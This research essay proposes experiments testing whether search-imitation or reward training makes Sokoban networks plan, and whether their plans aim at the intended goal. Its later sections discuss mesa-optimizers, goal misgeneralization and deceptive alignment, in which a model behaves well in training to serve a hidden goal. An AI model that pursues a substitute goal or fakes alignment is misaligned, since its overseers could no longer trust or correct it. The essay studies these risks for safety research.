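A search that uses the real rules of Sokoban can compute what would happen after a push the agent never makes, while a reward-trained agent learns the consequences of a push only by making it. If the agent trained to imitate search planned better, the cause could be this extra information about the game rather than search itself.

To test this, another arm could search with a learned model. The model should be a separate network, because training the DRC itself to predict future states might produce look-ahead directly. It should learn only from the agent's own moves, so that both arms have the same information about the rules. If search with the real rules produced more planning than search with the learned model, access to the rules would explain at least part of the advantage.

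Sokoban's rules are simple, so a learned model might soon become almost perfect. The difference would then be easiest to see early in training. With a poor model, the targets would contain errors as well as less information. Researchers should measure the model's accuracy throughout training, including on moves the agent rarely makes.

Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's learned model with the real simulator only at evaluation, so their results don't show how access to the simulator during training would change what the network learns.

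### What to measure

The proposal uses five main measures, most of which researchers have already applied to reward-trained DRCs.

Each probe predicts where the agent will go and which boxes it will push, so the correct answers depend on the agent's behaviour. An agent that wanders may be harder to predict even if it has a plan. Each network's probe scores therefore need to be compared with their own baselines, including one from a probe on an untrained DRC, fitted to the same agent's routes. It would also help to test whether one network's activations predict the other network's route as well as their own. If they do, the probe may be reading general information about how to solve the level rather than the agent's plan.

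To measure intervention success, researchers would write a new route into the network's memory and record how often the agent follows it, then subtract the success rate for random changes of the same size. They would need to tune the strength of the change for each network. Bush and colleagues had to make it four times as strong in both the ResNet and a DRC with nine layers and one tick. They also made their 200 test levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 original designs, so a comparison between arms should use more designs.

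To measure the benefit from extra ticks, researchers would hold the agent still at the start of each level and count how many more levels it solves. A strong network has fewer failures left to fix, so the share of failures fixed is a fairer measure than the rise in percentage points. Raising the solve rate from 60% to 66% fixes 15% of failures, while raising it from 90% to 94% fixes 40%.

Measuring the gain from extra steps can miss planning. After 100 million transitions of reward training, five extra steps let the nine-layer, one-tick DRC solve 5.3% more medium levels, but a DRC with one layer and nine ticks gained only 0.8%. Bush and colleagues could decode and change plans in both networks. The second network already runs nine ticks before every move, so extra steps may help it less.

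To measure plan length, researchers would use a probe to decode the planned box pushes before the agent's first move, then count how many of them the agent goes on to make before the first mistake in the decoded plan. Levels with corridors of different lengths, like those that Bush and colleagues used, would add a behavioural test.

**Larger levels.** A network that has learned a general way of extending routes should do better on larger boards than one that relies on familiar patterns. However, Bush and colleagues' DRC can't run on larger boards without changes, because some of its weights, including those that spread averages across the board, only work for 64 squares. The proposed experiment would need versions of these parts that work at any size, and every arm should have them from the start of training.

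If several arms showed planning, researchers could examine their weights for the plan extension kernels described in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Two networks can build equally good plans in different ways. For example, one might extend routes from both boxes and targets, and the other only from boxes.

### Which results would favour which explanation

The clearest evidence would come from networks with equal skill.

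| Explanation | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The DRC's design matters most | All trained DRCs have similar scores and similar kernels, whatever their training |
| Values from search encourage planning | Both deep-search updates produce more planning than the one-step versions |
| Full targets encourage planning | Search-distilled targets and KLENT both produce more planning than policy gradients |
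| Training positions matter most | Arms with search-chosen moves plan more, and the difference vanishes when networks train on the same positions |
| Learning from returns encourages planning | The ordinary policy gradient produces more planning than search-distilled targets, including on interventions and larger levels |

The last explanation is plausible because returns reflect how bad a mistake is, even though they contain little information about individual moves. Suppose a search almost never visits two moves, a harmless detour and a push that makes the level unsolvable. Cross-entropy penalises the network equally for giving either move a 5% probability. But the detour lowers the return by about 0.02 points, while the push can lower it by more than 10. Reward training therefore puts more pressure on the network to detect such pushes, which often requires looking ahead.

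More than one explanation could be true. For example, deep search might help only with a full target, or only when search also chooses the moves. Unlike a single comparison of AlphaZero with PPO, the separate arms would show this.

Some results would remain ambiguous:

- High probe scores with failed interventions could mean that the network represents its future route without using that representation. The intervention could also have targeted the wrong layer. In the nine-layer DRC, probes for box pushes were slightly better at layer 8, but changing those plans worked much better at layer 6.
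- A search-trained network might plan well but gain nothing from extra ticks. Its targets reward a good answer within the normal three ticks, so it may never have learned to use more time.
- Low scores on every measure could mean that the network plans in a form the probes don't detect. Bush and colleagues looked for routes stored square by square, which suits the reward-trained DRC. A network that imitates search might store sequences of actions instead.

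That last possibility could bias the experiment towards reward training, because researchers developed the tests on reward-trained networks. To reduce the bias, one team could study the search-trained networks first, without assuming a form for their plans, and then apply any new tests to every arm. Probes for the agent's next ten actions would also be easy to add. They found little in the reward-trained DRC, but could do better in a search-trained one.

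### Analysing dozens of networks

Ten arms with five training runs each would produce 50 networks. Matching copies separately by positions, compute and skill could triple the number to analyse, not counting the controls. Running existing probes and interventions on 150 networks mostly takes computing time. Discovering how an unfamiliar network works takes much more labour, which may be one reason studies have usually examined only a few networks in depth.

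AI agents could do some of this work. The agents in Du and Chung's October 2026 study recovered an average of 75.8% of the known findings about planning in a Sokoban network, while other automated research systems recovered between 6% and 19%. Their system included an agent that discouraged the others from changing topic too soon, and it regularly prompted them to review their own work. Without these two features, recovery fell to 57.9%, and findings from interventions dropped sharply.

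The agents didn't discover that the network plans bidirectionally, from both boxes and targets. This is a serious omission for the proposed experiment, because search imitation and reward might both produce networks that plan but differ in details like this. Agents that only checked whether both networks plan could miss such a difference and report that the two kinds of training had the same effect.

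The 75.8% figure may also overstate how well agents would do on a new network. The original Sokoban paper was public well before the study, so the models could have seen it in training, although the agents had no web access. The agents probably weren't just recalling the paper, since they missed the bidirectional search mentioned in its abstract. The score counts only the correct findings the agents recovered, so it doesn't measure how often they would report a plan in a network that has none.

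Researchers could measure that error rate by giving agents a mix of trained and untrained networks without saying which is which. They could also include the DRC whose route-building mechanism is already known, to see whether newer agents find both directions of planning. People could then check the interventions and study a few networks from each arm in detail. It would make sense for people to train the networks too, because when Du and Chung set a different task in which agents had to do the training themselves, the agents recovered only 41.9% of the known findings.

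## What the answer would say about learned optimizers

Even if the experiment found that both kinds of training produce networks that plan, it would still matter what the plans were for, since a network that plans well towards the wrong result could do more harm than one that relies on habit. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer and explained why training might produce one.

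### When training might select an optimizer

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the designer did the searching. Similarly, gradient descent searches for good weights, but the network it finds may contain only heuristics. If the network also searches, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective.

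The main argument concerns variety. Suppose a task has $N$ kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Training has a total of $P$ units of optimization to spend. Building a network that can do $x$ units of its own optimization in each situation costs $f(x)$, and training spreads the rest over all $N$ situations. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training picks the $x$ that maximises

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

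For example, if $f(x)=50x^2$, the best $x$ is $N/100$. With ten kinds of situation, $x$ is 0.1, so nearly all the work goes into tuning heuristics. With a thousand, $x$ rises to 10, because a search procedure works in every kind of situation while each heuristic helps in only one.

In this model, $P$ doesn't affect the best $x$ as long as it is at least $f(x)$. Both arms of the proposed experiment train on the same levels, so $N$ is the same for both. The richer information in visit shares would therefore change how much planning a network learns only if it made planning easier to find, which would lower $f$. The model is crude, though, because Sokoban levels don't need completely separate policies. A rule like "don't push a box into a corner" helps in nearly all of them.

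Other factors could favour either heuristics or search. Training tends to produce simple solutions, and a general maze-solving procedure can be shorter to describe than a list of the turns through one long maze. Memory helps a network search by letting it store intermediate results. Limits on computing time favour heuristics learned during training.

### Search built into the system

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that hard-coded search, such as MCTS, might reduce the benefit of a network learning to search internally, because the system needs less optimization beyond what its programmers built in. Whether this predicts less planning in search-trained networks depends on how training uses the search.

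If the whole system is trained on its results with the search running, the network gains little by repeating the search's work. AlphaZero-style training instead compares the policy network's unaided output with the search's visit shares, so internal look-ahead lowers the loss however good the external search is. Leela's look-ahead is therefore compatible with the suggestion, which doesn't really cover a search that provides training targets but doesn't run when the network is evaluated.

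Directly testing the suggestion that hard-coded search reduces the need for learned search would require another experimental arm. In this arm, a network would feed its outputs into a small hard-coded search before every move and learn only from the returns of the combined system. Researchers would then switch the search off and look for plans inside the network. If the suggestion is right, this network should plan less than an ordinary reward-trained one.

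The same paper suggests that hard-coded search may have a second benefit, because developers can specify or train its objective directly. If one part of a system learns only to predict reward, training corrects its bad predictions even when they happen to lead to good actions. The predictions could still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. A developer who distils a search into a policy network and deploys only the network also loses this benefit, because the objective is no longer in a separate part that people can inspect.

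### Four predictions about the two kinds of training

Search targets might make planning unnecessary for the network. The search has already computed the consequences of each move, so the network only has to learn which answer goes with each position. If heuristics fit those answers well, planning can reduce the error only slightly. This argument is weakest on unseen levels, where the network gets no answers from the search and its heuristics would have to generalise well enough to replace it.

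The opposite prediction is that planning is the most compact way to reproduce the targets. One rule, "search from here", generates the right answer for millions of positions, while heuristics need many exceptions. However, this rule can be slow to run. A 25-simulation search examines up to 25 positions, one after another, and a three-layer, three-tick DRC has only nine rounds of computation before each move. The network would need a planning method that takes less computation but usually reaches the same conclusions.

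The second prediction probably merits testing first, because Leela learned some look-ahead even though search supplied a target for every training position. But game results also trained the layers where look-ahead formed, so this evidence is inconclusive.

The case that reward training pushes a network to discover planning is strongest in games where one early mistake can make winning impossible. The Sokoban networks did learn to plan from reward alone, but that doesn't show that reward required planning. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about their Sokoban network, FAR.AI researchers found that it sometimes began with greedy moves that made the level unsolvable. They point out that this could be a reasonable response to the penalty for each step, because solving fewer levels more quickly can earn more reward.

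Reward training might also stop at heuristics because gradient descent can't reach a planner. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues note that a search algorithm may not help at all until much of it is in place. The argument's weakness is that it assumes planning is useless until it is nearly complete. A Sokoban network that extends a route by one square can avoid some mistakes, and each further square helps it avoid more, so training could build that kind of planner gradually.

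These predictions have different consequences for safety. If search targets reduced planning, copying search might produce capable systems with fewer mesa-optimizers. If they increased it, developers couldn't avoid mesa-optimizers just by not training on reward. Either way, the aims of any planners that did form would remain an open question.

### Why the aim could differ from the reward

Training selects a network for its behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that aims for red things would earn the same reward there as one that aims for doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would skilfully find its way to the red objects instead of the doors.

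Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that received reward only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but reaching the end coincided with getting the coin during training.

Several things could make a network more likely to learn a substitute aim than the intended one. Many aims usually fit the training data, and some are simpler than the intended one. A substitute can also take less computation to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with human evolution. People evolved a direct desire to avoid pain, so a child who stubs a toe doesn't have to work out how the injury affects its chances of having descendants. They also expect networks to become good at pursuing substitutes before they learn how these relate to the real objective, because the second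 skill depends on the first.

Training a network to imitate search adds another way its learned aim could differ from the reward. The search is meant to maximise reward, but it relies on value estimates that may be wrong, and the network could copy the resulting mistakes. The network could also generalise badly from good targets.

### What the Sokoban and chess networks can tell us

A trained network raises three separate questions: whether it plans, what its plans aim at, and whether that aim persists in new situations. The findings from Sokoban and chess mainly address the first. In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues list two research objectives: to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is.

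The FAR.AI team calls its Sokoban network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further and concludes that the network shows agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The paper also reports a small difference between the network's learned values and the reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 points for each step, but the values stored in the route channels don't reflect a route's length. Shorter routes connect first, and the team exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

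This is some evidence about the goal of the network's plans, but it comes from levels where getting boxes onto targets was the only sensible goal. It doesn't show which features of a target affect the network's plans, or what the network would do if those features appeared separately.

It is also debatable whether the network counts as an optimizer. In an earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, FAR.AI doubted that it searched explicitly. Researchers later found that the network builds competing routes, which is closer to explicit search, but the outcome depends partly on which route connects first. One commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box* asked whether extra time might only let the network extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network would. The route-building mechanism answers that objection well. Another commenter doubted that the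 network would behave as a utility maximizer, and this doubt remains.

The post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler case, a network that can connect any two points in a maze. The post calls the network technically a learned optimizer, but says it is of limited use for studying more capable ones because it can pursue so few goals.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* instead uses the example of a chess grandmaster with one second per move, who probably relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation. The post suggests that current networks may be similar, with heuristics that approximate parts of optimization without amounting to a clean search. This seems especially plausible for a network trained to imitate search results.

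Jenner, who led the work on Leela's look-ahead, called the results "only mildly useful for AI safety". Learned search matters for safety mainly when a network has a compact, explicit objective that could be changed to redirect the same search towards a new goal. Jenner thinks Leela is unlikely to have such an objective, although the team didn't look for one. Leela might search using chess-specific heuristics without representing the goal of winning.

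The closest evidence from chess about a network's aims comes from puzzles where Leela found the right move but a preference for safe play seems to have overridden it. Sandmann and colleagues found that 63.4% of these solutions lasted until the final feed-forward layer, near the output. The search used in training would also have favoured these moves, but the team thinks such positions probably never occurred in training. This looks a little like goal misgeneralization, but the preference overrode the look-ahead instead of directing it, so it is better evidence that a network's plans don't always decide its actions.

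### A test that separates two goals

Researchers could add a goal test to the matched training arms. In every training level, each Sokoban target would have two marks, a ring and a red background, and no other square would have either. The test levels would have four squares with only a ring and four with only a red background. Each test level would appear twice, with the marks swapped the second time, so that the result wouldn't depend on which squares are easier to reach.

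During training, "push boxes onto rings" and "push boxes onto red squares" would earn identical rewards for every possible action. The search results would not separate the two goals either, because the rings and red squares coincide in every position the search simulates. Neither returns nor visit shares would therefore contain any information about which goal the developers intended. If networks in the two arms chose different marks in testing, the difference would have to come from how the training signals shaped their features or from chance differences between runs.

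Search might have an advantage in a variation where the training targets always lie along the right-hand wall and the rival goal is "push boxes to the right-hand wall". A box on an ordinary square by that wall earns no reward. Search can reveal this in simulation, while the reward-trained network has to push a box there to learn it. If the search-trained network learned the intended goal more reliably, a likely reason would be that search had tested actions the agent rarely took.

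A policy could also do poorly on the test levels because it is confused. To check for this, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested policies on levels where the true and substitute goals coincide, to confirm that they were still capable. On levels that separate the goals, it also measured the return each policy would have earned under the substitute goal. A low true return with a high substitute return suggests a wrong goal, while low returns on both suggest that the policy has stopped working.

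The next step is to decode the planned box routes before the first move and record which marks they lead to. Bush and colleagues' probes could do this, as long as researchers fit them only on levels where the marks coincide. Arghal and colleagues take a similar approach with a language model, using probes to decode its beliefs and plans and comparing these with its behaviour, including in tasks with several goals.

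Suppose a network pushes 80% of boxes onto red squares. If its decoded routes also lead there, and changing those routes redirects the boxes, then red squares are probably the goal of its plans. If the decoded routes lead to rings instead, something outside the decoded plan determines where the boxes go.

In FAR.AI's network, some channels store target locations, and the network extends routes backwards from them. Researchers could test this more directly by copying the activation for a target onto an ordinary floor square. If the network extended a route from that square and the agent pushed a box there, the experiment would show that the activation sets the destination of the agent's plans. This would be a limited form of the redirectable search that Jenner doubts Leela has. It wouldn't show that the network could pursue any goal other than moving boxes to chosen squares.

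### Testing whether the aim lasts

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides a design that the persistence test could follow. Brown and Young used PPO to train agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first.

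The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. The researchers used some of the pairs to give each object a score. For 89.7% of the remaining pairs, they could use these scores to predict which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. The agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

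They explain this with a simple model in which training raises the value of a goal's features until their total reaches a ceiling $V$. If an agent starts with no preferences and the features don't affect each other, a ring on a red background divides that value as

$$v_{\text{ring}}=V\frac{s_{\text{ring}}^2}{s_{\text{ring}}^2+s_{\text{red}}^2},\qquad
v_{\text{red}}=V\frac{s_{\text{red}}^2}{s_{\text{ring}}^2+s_{\text{red}}^2},$$

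where $s$ measures how readily the network learns each feature. With $V=5$ and the ring twice as easy to learn, the values are 4 and 1. The probability of choosing a ring over a red square is $1/(1+e^{-(4-1)})$, or about 95%, ignoring cases where the agent reaches neither.

Suppose a second stage rewards red squares without rings. The value of red rises to 5 while the value of rings stays at 4, so the agent chooses red only about 73% of the time. An agent trained on red squares from the start would choose red about 99% of the time, and the difference is the lasting effect of the first goal.

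The proposed experiment could add the same second training stage to both arms and compare how long the original preference lasts in each. It should also repeat the test on larger levels and unfamiliar wall layouts, because an aim that persists through further training can still change in a new setting.

Brown and Young trained each agent only once and didn't look for plans inside any of them, so their results suggest what might happen but aren't evidence about planners. A version of their model that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the agents' preferences. An agent can have consistent, lasting preferences without planning, so the goal test has to include decoded plans.

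### What each outcome would support

| Result when the marks separate | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Both arms plan routes to the same mark and follow them | The network's design and the ease of learning each mark affect the aim more than the training signal does |
| The arms consistently plan routes to different marks | The training signal affects the aim, even when both goals fit the training data equally well |
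| Decoded routes lead to one mark, but boxes go to the other | Something outside the decoded plan controls the choice |
| Each network uses whichever marks are closest | Both marks count as targets, so neither goal alone describes the aim |
| Boxes reach neither mark, though ordinary levels remain easy | The network can't handle separated marks, and the test says little about its aim |
| The preferred mark changes on larger levels or after more training | The aim doesn't persist |

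As with the planning tests, each arm would need several training runs, because networks trained in the same way might choose different marks.

The most worrying result would be a network that planned long, difficult routes to the wrong mark. A network with the same preference but weak planning would often get stuck on the way. Researchers should include some separated levels that greedy play can't solve and record how often each arm completes them in the unintended way. This would measure competent pursuit of the wrong objective, which is what concerns Hubinger and colleagues.

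The test wouldn't address the most serious scenario in "Risks from Learned Optimization", deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer behaves well during training because it understands that this serves a different goal of its own. A small Sokoban network has no information about its training process and no apparent way to form such a strategy. Finding the intended goal in both arms would therefore offer little reassurance about much more capable systems.
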